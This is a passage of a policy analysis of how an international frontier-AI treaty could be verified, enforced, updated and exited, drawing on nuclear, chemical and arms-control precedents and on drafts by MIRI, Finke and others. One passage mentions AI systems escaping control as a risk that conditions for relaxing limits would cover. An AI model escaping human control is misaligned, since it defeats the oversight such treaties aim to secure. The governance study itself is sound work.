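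The Baruch Plan probably faced bigger obstacles than its removal of the veto over punishment. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and the plan gave him little reason to stop because it left the United States with a monopoly during the transition. Foreign officials would also have run Soviet mines and factories even if the plan had preserved the veto.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, shows that states can accept some of what Baruch proposed. Six Western European states founded it in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can access civilian nuclear sites, records and staff at any time. If anyone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order that it go ahead. The Commission can also punish companies by withdrawing their nuclear material or putting them under outside management for up to four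 months. It put a German fuel company under such management in 1990 after an unrecorded shipment of enriched uranium to the United States.

Euratom even owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian programmes. But this ownership gives it far less control than Baruch's authority would have had, because the treaty gives the companies that hold the material an unlimited right to use it, provided they follow the rules.

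Euratom's founders were allies already building common institutions. They accepted the same civilian inspections and expected American fuel and technology in return. Most importantly, the treaty exempts material for military use, so France could share control of its nuclear industry and still develop the bomb it tested in 1960. Baruch, by contrast, had asked rivals to put their most important weapons programme under common control.

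A frontier AI treaty would face a problem closer to Baruch's, and some proposals revive his solution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes plans under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. China already has strong AI developers, so such a laboratory would not preserve an American monopoly as the Baruch Plan would have. But the United States and China would both have to give up their leading national programmes, and a military exemption like Euratom's would leave out much of what each country fears from the other.

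### A council of two

Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, the United States and China would form a two-member Executive Council that acts only when both agree, so neither could be outvoted. The council would oversee and fund a technical body and appoint its head, and either member could veto the body's decisions.

Any party could request a challenge inspection, but both council members would have to approve it. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Virginia, and China could block one in Guizhou. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by excluding the accused state from the vote.

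An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council could then require more monitoring, order the state to surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions. But here too, it could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent.

Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered. If one country had credible evidence that the other was trying to build superintelligence, it could act without the council's approval. Each country's final safeguard would therefore be its ability to act against the other, as in their other military relations.

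The remaining members would have much less protection. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their proposals, and any amendment the council agreed on would immediately apply to all members. The council could also limit the world's annual production of AI chips. A country like France could join the treaty and later have to obey stricter terms that it had opposed.

Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members and expect powerful states to bargain for seats. Each new member would reduce unequal status but add another veto. If each member independently had an 80% chance of supporting a necessary change, a council of two would approve it unanimously 64% of the time, a council of five 33% and a council of ten 11%.

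The technical body's power over research would reach furthest into domestic life. One of its divisions, with a representative from each party, would decide which research on training methods and AI chips was prohibited and which was "controlled", and so open to monitoring. It could later change these categories, subject to the council's veto. Parties would have to stop anyone in their territory from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would gain domestic sovereignty because their national agencies would impose the penalties, but outsiders would decide much of what they had to punish.

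The draft would also authorise "protective actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, that was trying to develop superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They would be a last resort, and the attacking state would have to explain its target and promise to stop once the threat ended. Other parties would agree not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but it would decide by consensus, so the United States and China could each block criticism of its own attacks.

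Members would at least have accepted this risk when they joined, but a state outside the treaty would not have, and under ordinary treaty law an agreement cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one. A strike would violate the target's Westphalian sovereignty, and threatening one would undermine its freedom to decline the treaty, which is part of its international legal sovereignty.

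Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly would strengthen deterrence and let the treaty restrict its use. The argument is reasonable if, as they believe, superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. A government that doubts this would see the treaty as two rivals giving each other permission to bomb third countries.

Other proposals have milder penalties. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a first violation would lead to mandatory corrections and closer monitoring. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body. Each participating state would decide whether to respond by restricting exports or cutting off access to shared computing power, so the body would need less authority.

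### Automatic inspections and reports without rulings

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual monitoring data trigger inspections automatically, which would prevent any council member from blocking an inspection of itself. But they leave how to set the trigger for later work.

A sensitive trigger could produce an unmanageable number of inspections. In a country with 100 data centres, testing each one daily with a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 365 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.05%, even if nobody cheated. The parties could reduce the burden by requiring two independent sensors to detect an anomaly, or by giving the host a day to explain it before inspectors set out.

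The staff who run such a system would also need to be credible to both sides. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues argue in *Who Watches?* that the frequent use of international inspectors in adversarial situations shows how valuable an institution's credibility is. An automatic alarm from an American-controlled system would be unlikely to persuade China to open a military data centre.

At the other extreme, a joint body could collect and report information without ruling on anything. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, comes close to this. It describes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and consultations after incidents. A small permanent secretariat could extend this by comparing the two countries' declarations and sending both governments the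 same list of discrepancies. Neither government would have to accept the secretariat's judgement, so the loss of Westphalian sovereignty would be very small.

Some American analysts would begin with even less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms-control agreement. The Center for American Progress suggests that they define what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing frontier development. Agreeing on that definition in advance would leave the two governments less room to argue about whether a reported incident mattered.

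If a body can only report, a dispute can continue for years. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a joint commission where the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss compliance, but the commission could not decide who was right. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989.

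The United States had time to wait because the radar was visible and still unfinished, but a forbidden training run might finish within weeks. A secretariat would therefore work best for small discrepancies and early warnings, while each government kept the option of suspending its own obligations if the other refused to explain a serious discrepancy.

### Limits that go out of date

Even if the parties agree on who declares violations, the limit itself will soon need revision. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues use, then a limit that allows the same capability must fall at the same rate:

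limit after *t* years = original limit ÷ 3ᵗ

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and after just over four to 10²², the level at which MIRI's draft currently begins monitoring. The minimum cluster size for monitoring would shrink too. If it fell from 16 H100s at the same rate, the treaty would apply to a single H100 after about two and a half years.

Treaty procedures can be too slow for updating AI limits. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the family of chemicals used in the attack to the treaty's most restricted list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If revising an AI limit took as long, a developer could by then use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that had originally required about twelve times as much.

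Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. This is one reason they want to restrict research. If the restrictions worked, the compute limits would go out of date more slowly and outside officials would need to change them less often, but the parties would have to accept outside control over research.

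Experts don't agree on which direction the limits should move. Belfield describes a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that should rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. Scher and colleagues expect their threshold to fall so that it continues to exclude dangerous abilities. The choice depends on whether the treaty is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day or everything above a fixed level of danger, so it would be a mistake to leave it to engineers as a technical update.

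### Who pays for flexible rules

Reviews alone don't determine who has the authority to change a limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for annual meetings and for revisions every couple of months. They note that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and a vetoed Californian bill delegated such revisions to officials. National legislatures can overrule those officials or take back their powers. An international agreement needs another way to protect states that disagree.

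| Way of changing a limit | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent from each state | New protocols to a treaty | Everyone, if the old limit becomes unsafe in the meantime |
| Opt-outs | Whaling convention | States that keep the stricter rule |
| Expiry dates | Emergency limits in MIRI's draft | States that need the rule renewed |
| Vetoes for major powers | MIRI's Executive Council | Members without a veto |
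| A formula set in advance | American plans for updating medical AI | Whoever loses if the forecast is wrong |
| Binding majority vote | Montreal Protocol | The outvoted minority |

Asking states to consent to each rule change protects Westphalian sovereignty best. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, in which states first agree on general aims and later negotiate detailed protocols. This process is useful for adding a new subject to an agreement, but too slow for a limit that might need to change several times a year.

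Opt-out procedures are faster because a new rule binds every state that doesn't object. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected within the permitted 90 days, so the ban did not bind it, and it still hunts whales commercially. An AI agreement could tolerate an opt-out by a country with few chips. But if China opted out of a lower training limit, the United States would have little reason to observe the limit either.

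An expiry date limits how long a state must follow a decision it opposes. MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change compute limits, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft does not make clear whether the United States or China could veto the change during those 30 days, when a veto would matter most.

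If the old limit returns when an emergency limit expires and the council disagrees, a country that prefers looser rules only has to wait. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the opposite default for sanctions. Once a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality. An AI treaty could keep an emergency limit in place until the council voted to remove it, but then either the United States or China could make a temporary limit permanent by blocking that vote.

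A formula for rule changes would let states see before they sign how the rules could change. Rost describes a similar approach at the US Food and Drug Administration, which can approve a plan for updating an AI medical device in advance. The manufacturer then needs a new review only for changes outside the plan. A treaty could let the technical body lower the training limit by up to a factor of three each year if agreed tests showed that models were becoming more efficient. Larger reductions would need new consent from the states. States would delegate much less than if they gave the body an open-ended power to change the limit, but the process could be too slow after another jump in efficiency like the one the transformer brought.

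The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that states will sometimes accept binding rule changes. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote in favor, including majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member, with no right to opt out. In practice, members have made these changes by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

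An AI treaty could adapt this rule by requiring approval from the United States, China and a majority of the other members to change a limit permanently. The two main powers would each keep a veto, and the other members could block a change that served only those two. In an emergency, the technical body could temporarily lower the limit by a small amount, within a range that every member had accepted when it joined.

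## Joining, exclusion, coercion and withdrawal

A government that dislikes a treaty's limits, or how other members can change them, can stay out or withdraw. These choices are part of its international legal sovereignty, which here covers the standing to sign a treaty, the freedom to refuse, and some right to withdraw.

A state that voluntarily signs an agreement is exercising this sovereignty, as the Court held in the *Wimbledon* case. But when a powerful state imposes terms on one too weak to refuse, Krasner counts this as a violation of both kinds of sovereignty.

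The right to leave is the least secure of the three because it depends on what the treaty says. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless all the other members agree or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. An unforeseen change of circumstances justifies withdrawal only in extreme cases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that one such case might be a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

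### States that never joined

A treaty's members may refuse to trade with outsiders. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its first nuclear test in 1974 most suppliers gradually cut off nuclear trade with it, until they made an exception in 2008. The cutoff hurt India, but no foreign official gained any authority there, and India remained free to stay out of the treaty.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI would similarly bar members from selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They add that members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. For a country with no chip industry, this would come close to Gruber's "go it alone" power, because the country could no longer carry on as before.

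Forcibly inspecting a non-member's data centre would violate its Westphalian sovereignty, and also its international legal sovereignty, because the state never consented. Remotely disabling chips that a non-member had already bought would have much the same effect, even though nobody would enter its territory.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but not if it signed because of economic pressure. MIRI's draft treaty would authorise military strikes on non-members as a last resort, so a government that joined to avoid a strike could later argue that the treaty was void.

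### Taiwan

Taiwan might want to join a verification agreement but be unable to. It governs itself and controls its borders, but only about a dozen governments recognise it, and China claims it as a province. It also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

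Applied literally, MIRI's ban on sales to non-members would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling TSMC the machines it needs to make chips for everyone else, if Taiwan counted as a non-member. If Taiwan counted as part of China instead, Beijing would be responsible for declaring TSMC's factories, which Taipei would never accept.

Nuclear inspectors have worked around a similar difficulty for more than fifty years. The United States at first inspected the nuclear material it supplied to Taiwan. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, the United States, Taiwan and the IAEA signed an agreement that let the agency inspect it instead. When the United States ended official relations with Taiwan in 1979, American law kept the agreement in force. The two sides now deal with each other through nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan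 and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office.

Under a newer nuclear cooperation agreement, which the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, Taiwan agrees to treat all its nuclear material and equipment as if the United States had supplied it, so the inspections cover everything. In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection measures through an exchange of letters, without a new treaty. The *IAEA* page of Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, describes continuing routine and unannounced inspections.

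Taiwan gives up a good deal of Westphalian sovereignty in return. It may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it needs American consent to bring in new nuclear material. If the IAEA stopped its inspections, American officials could demand records, install equipment and enter any place necessary to account for the material. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, but the main controls would still apply to material already on the island.

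The inspections did not stop Taiwan from secretly working towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States forced it to stop in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been working for the CIA defected.

Taiwan has no comparable arrangement for chemicals. It cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and WTO's *International export regulations and control* explains that members may not send the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 the ban has also covered a second group of chemicals, and exports of a third group require a certificate stating how the buyer will use them. The convention's drafters meant these limits to encourage reluctant states to join, but they also apply to Taiwan, which is not able to.

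Kassenova (2011), in *A 'Black Hole' in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, found that Taiwan had copied the control lists of four export-control groups that it could not join. Enforcement was weaker, and people responsible for fourteen illegal shipments to North Korea received only minimum suspended sentences. Voluntary compliance is useful, but an AI treaty would need someone to check it.

The parties to an AI treaty could handle TSMC's factories in at least five ways.

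| Arrangement | Beijing | Taipei | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| China declares the factories | Its claim to Taiwan gains support | Loses authority over its main industry to a rival government | A rival gains power over its chip supply |
| Three-party agreement on the nuclear model | Tolerates an American role but recognises nothing new | Keeps its trade but depends on Washington | Keeps its influence and answers for Taiwan's compliance |
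| Separate membership under a neutral name | Accepts Taipei as a member, though not as a state | Gains standing and perhaps a vote | Loses its role as go-between |
| Contract between inspectors and TSMC | Avoids the recognition issue but gets no government guarantee | Must let a company admit foreign inspectors | Can enforce the contract through export rules |
| Counting from outside Taiwan | Gets a less certain count | Gives up almost nothing | Must share supply-chain data with Beijing |

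Taiwan's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a precedent for joining separately from China. It joined in January 2002, a month after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". But the WTO admits customs territories as well as states. An arms control agreement with a similar rule would be new, and China would probably resist it.

Counting chips from outside Taiwan would rely on tracking their parts. Each H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from two or three companies. If suppliers sent five million stacks to Taiwan for H100s, they should yield slightly under a million finished chips. If customs counted far fewer, that would suggest some had gone missing. This method would work less well if TSMC's customers used many different designs or if Taiwanese factories made more of the memory themselves.

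The three-party agreement looks most practical because Beijing has long tolerated the nuclear version. China would also have a strong reason to want it, since most of the chips go to American companies. Taipei would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors, but it might accept international staff from other countries who counted chips as they left the factory, much as American inspectors monitored the gates at Votkinsk. This would keep TSMC's manufacturing secrets inside the factory.

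### Inspections imposed on Iraq

Iraq shows what inspectors can achieve when the host has little choice. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international inspection, with an embargo on its oil until it complied. Iraq had already promised, as a UN member, to carry out the Council's decisions, but it accepted these terms with its army beaten and its exports blocked, which is close to what Krasner calls imposition.

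IAEA inspectors dismantled Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and a special UN commission supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had also made biological weapons.

Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998. It had accused them of spying, and American officials later acknowledged that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence. That December, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for the strikes their draft would allow.

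UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. They had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and American search teams found none afterwards. The earlier inspections had worked better than Washington believed. A government allowed to act on its own suspicions about a secret AI project could make the same mistake.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

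North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty freely in 1985. When inspections began in 1992, samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA, drawing on American satellite images, demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

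North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under a 1994 deal with the United States, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The United States then accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the fuel shipments stopped, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The next month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following day, claiming it had served all but the last day of its notice period in 1993.

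Finke notes that many members still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty. Their refusal did not stop the country from testing a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had detected the original discrepancy and verified the freeze, but they could not keep North Korea in the treaty.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors stronger rights of access. If Iran and the IAEA disagreed about a visit to an undeclared site, they had 14 days to settle the dispute. If they failed, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, its three European partners and the European Union could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China.

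The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States still left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

Iran hasn't let the IAEA into its bombed nuclear sites since the attacks. The agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kilograms, a stock that inspectors should normally check every month (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Iran says it is committed to resuming inspections but cannot discuss them while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy,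 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran also wants assurances that what it tells the IAEA will stay confidential. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Whether or not Iran's concern is justified, an AI treaty would create a similar one, because a register of data centres could be used as a list of targets.

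Harack and colleagues suggest reducing the risk for military chips by having both sides check and seal a small data centre built into a shipping container. The owner could then move it anywhere, while sensors inside reported on tampering and use without revealing its location. They call the idea highly speculative, and it would suit running models better than a large training run.

### The end of New START

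In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, stopping verification without leaving the treaty. The treaty let either side withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty and cited US support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld some of its own data in response.

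Until then the treaty had worked well. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After the suspension, both governments said they would respect the limits on weapons, but neither could check as thoroughly as before. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

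Verification in Iran and Russia ended because of wider conflicts, not because inspectors had stopped finding useful evidence, so better sensors would not have kept it going. An AI treaty could break down for similar reasons, and its members would have much less time to respond.

### How fast a state could resume training

North Korea tested its first bomb nearly four years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state that still had 100,000 H100s when it left an AI treaty could exceed MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. If it continued training a permitted model that had already used 9 × 10²³ FLOP, it could pass the limit in about 42 minutes.

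A government that exceeded the compute limit would not immediately have a much better model. The same chips would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. The government would also need data, code and experienced staff, although it could prepare all of these before withdrawing.

The treaty could slow a restart by restricting how data centres are built. If operators had to connect chips in small groups with slow links between them, a state would have to rewire its clusters before a large run. The rewiring would probably take weeks, and satellites might not detect it. But the state would give up little sovereignty under this rule, because the chips would stay on its territory and no foreigner could switch them off.

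### Do notice periods help?

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time it opened. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would undermine this calculation. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

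A long notice period for withdrawal protects members from each other but leaves them exposed to outsiders. If China decided to leave, the United States would want as much warning as possible. But if a non-member were about to overtake both countries, each would want to leave quickly.

Notice also gives the departing state time to prepare. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and used the time to design the largest battleships ever built. An AI developer could spend four months collecting data and testing code without breaking a compute limit.

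The bigger weakness is that a state can ignore the notice period, as North Korea largely did in 2003. An AI treaty could let members suspend their own obligations immediately if another member cut off monitoring for more than a few days. International law already allows this after a serious breach, but a clear rule would save states from arguing about whether one had occurred. The rule would need an exception for technical faults so that members couldn't suspend their obligations over a broken cable.

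MIRI's draft has a much stricter exit clause. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still face military strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in other treaties.

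Under these terms, a state could end its membership but would remain bound by the restrictions that made it want to leave. This removes most of the value of the right to withdraw, so members would give up more international legal sovereignty by accepting the clause than through anything an inspector might do. The clause would also bind future governments that had never agreed to it.

Finke instead proposes a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering risks such as AI systems escaping control and catastrophic misuse. The members would have to agree to those conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Experts would therefore advise on when to loosen the limits but could not keep a state in the treaty against its will.

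A state could also leave early because of "extraordinary events", a phrase found in many arms control treaties. Finke rates such clauses highly for preserving sovereignty but poorly for tracking whether AI has become safer, since each government judges for itself what counts as extraordinary. Under a fixed term, companies might prepare large training runs for the day it expired. Finke's plan still seems easier to accept than MIRI's, since a government would know when its commitment ended.

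### Keeping chips in a neutral country

States could also discourage members from leaving. Harack and colleagues suggest that members keep some of their chips in neutral countries and lose access to those chips if they leave. The members could move chips abroad gradually and at the same pace, so that neither side took a much larger risk than the other.

How many chips they would have to move depends on the limit. Suppose the members wanted a forbidden run to take at least a year after a state left. The number of H100s it could keep at home would be:

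chips at home = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds in a year)

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so the state could keep about 79 chips under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 7,900 under 10²⁶, and 79,000 under 10²⁷. A strict limit would send almost every advanced chip abroad, including those that run ordinary services for hospitals and businesses, while a loose one would let the country keep a substantial industry at home.

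Facing worse consequences for leaving isn't by itself a loss of sovereignty. The state would have agreed to them in advance, its government could still decide to leave, and no outsider would gain authority on its territory. Foreign control over the licences for its domestic chips would intrude more. Harack and colleagues point out that a state that controlled its own licences could leave freely.

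Relying on chips abroad would also reduce a country's domestic sovereignty. A government whose tax system and hospitals ran on computers in another state could not guarantee those services itself, and it would have to send sensitive data across its border. At the strictest limits this loss could be severe, and leaving might do so much harm that no government would use its right to leave.

The threat of losing the chips might not keep a determined state in the treaty. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves after it invaded Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting. Chips also lose value as newer models appear, so members would have to keep replacing those held abroad.

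The host country would gain some influence too. Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral centre used only for verification would give its host little power, but a site holding a large share of American or Chinese chips would be far more valuable. Dividing the chips among several hosts would reduce each host's influence. The treaty would also have to specify when a host could cut off access to the chips, because a host that did so on one member's accusation would in effect be deciding who had broken the treaty.

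## Which arrangements states are likely to accept

Heavy penalties for leaving a treaty make it harder to break, but they also make governments more hesitant to sign. The terms governments are likely to accept depend partly on their current aims and partly on an old problem in arms control: inspections that reassure one side can endanger the other.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to spend less, but they seldom do. A state could end its rival's fear of secret cheating by opening its territory to inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race.

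In their mathematical model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must first be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, this requires:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheating state could lose if the deal collapsed, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

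Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must catch at least 22% of attempts. If that chance doubles to 20%, monitoring must catch at least 63%. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring. This is a problem for limits on training runs, which can take only days or weeks.

The model also sets an upper limit on monitoring. If the verifying party learned too much, it might do better by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only when the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring did not carry this danger, the two sides in the model could always agree, because the inspected state could accept more of it.

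This theory is about information exposure. If it is right, many governments that object to inspections in the name of sovereignty are mainly protecting secrets. But the theory leaves out sovereignty, so it can't show that governments don't care about sovereignty.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger.

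Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because a factory for civilian planes could switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how weak its forces were. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was safe only while other countries didn't know.

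During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles without inspectors. The INF Treaty needed inspectors, and the two sides agreed only after narrowing the inspections enough to protect other secrets.

The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The rivals had other reasons to arm, so the fear of inspections need not have caused all of it. But the cases differ so much in period, weapons and governments that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

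### Telling civilian from military uses

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the difference depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. He draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to recognise and contains no civilian business. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets.

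Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's non-nuclear forces. This helps explain why so many states accept IAEA inspections.

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly from 1978 to 1989, when such weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft and inspections risked exposing other secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle whether a spacecraft was a weapon but could reveal too much about other American space systems.

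Frontier AI falls between these examples. A large cluster is an industrial site that is hard to hide and has few possible suppliers, but the same chips may serve both online shoppers and an intelligence agency. This favours limits on large clusters over limits on military uses of AI, because inspectors could check military uses only by examining the software and its purpose.

### Three inspections or seven

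Even a government that knows exactly what its instruments can detect must decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (2003) studied American policy on nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that coalitions within and between countries had to agree on that standard. The best-known dispute was over the number of inspections per year.

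In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American history. Members of the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many inspections the United States needed.

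A misunderstanding made agreement harder. In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with Soviet officials without an interpreter. The officials came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to explain that Dean had not made it. The United States later lowered its demand to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

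Science probably could not have settled the difference between three inspections and seven. Suppose that 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved their odds, and even a small chance of exposure might have deterred cheating. Whether 3% or 7% was enough depended on how much risk each government would accept.

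Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also exploit real uncertainty. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Daley notes that opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and the consequences of being caught.

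The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. In ten private meetings in January 1963, they also discussed inspection procedures and automatic seismic stations, and the State Department records that substantive differences remained. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections at all. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could detect from outside the testing country, but underground tests continued.

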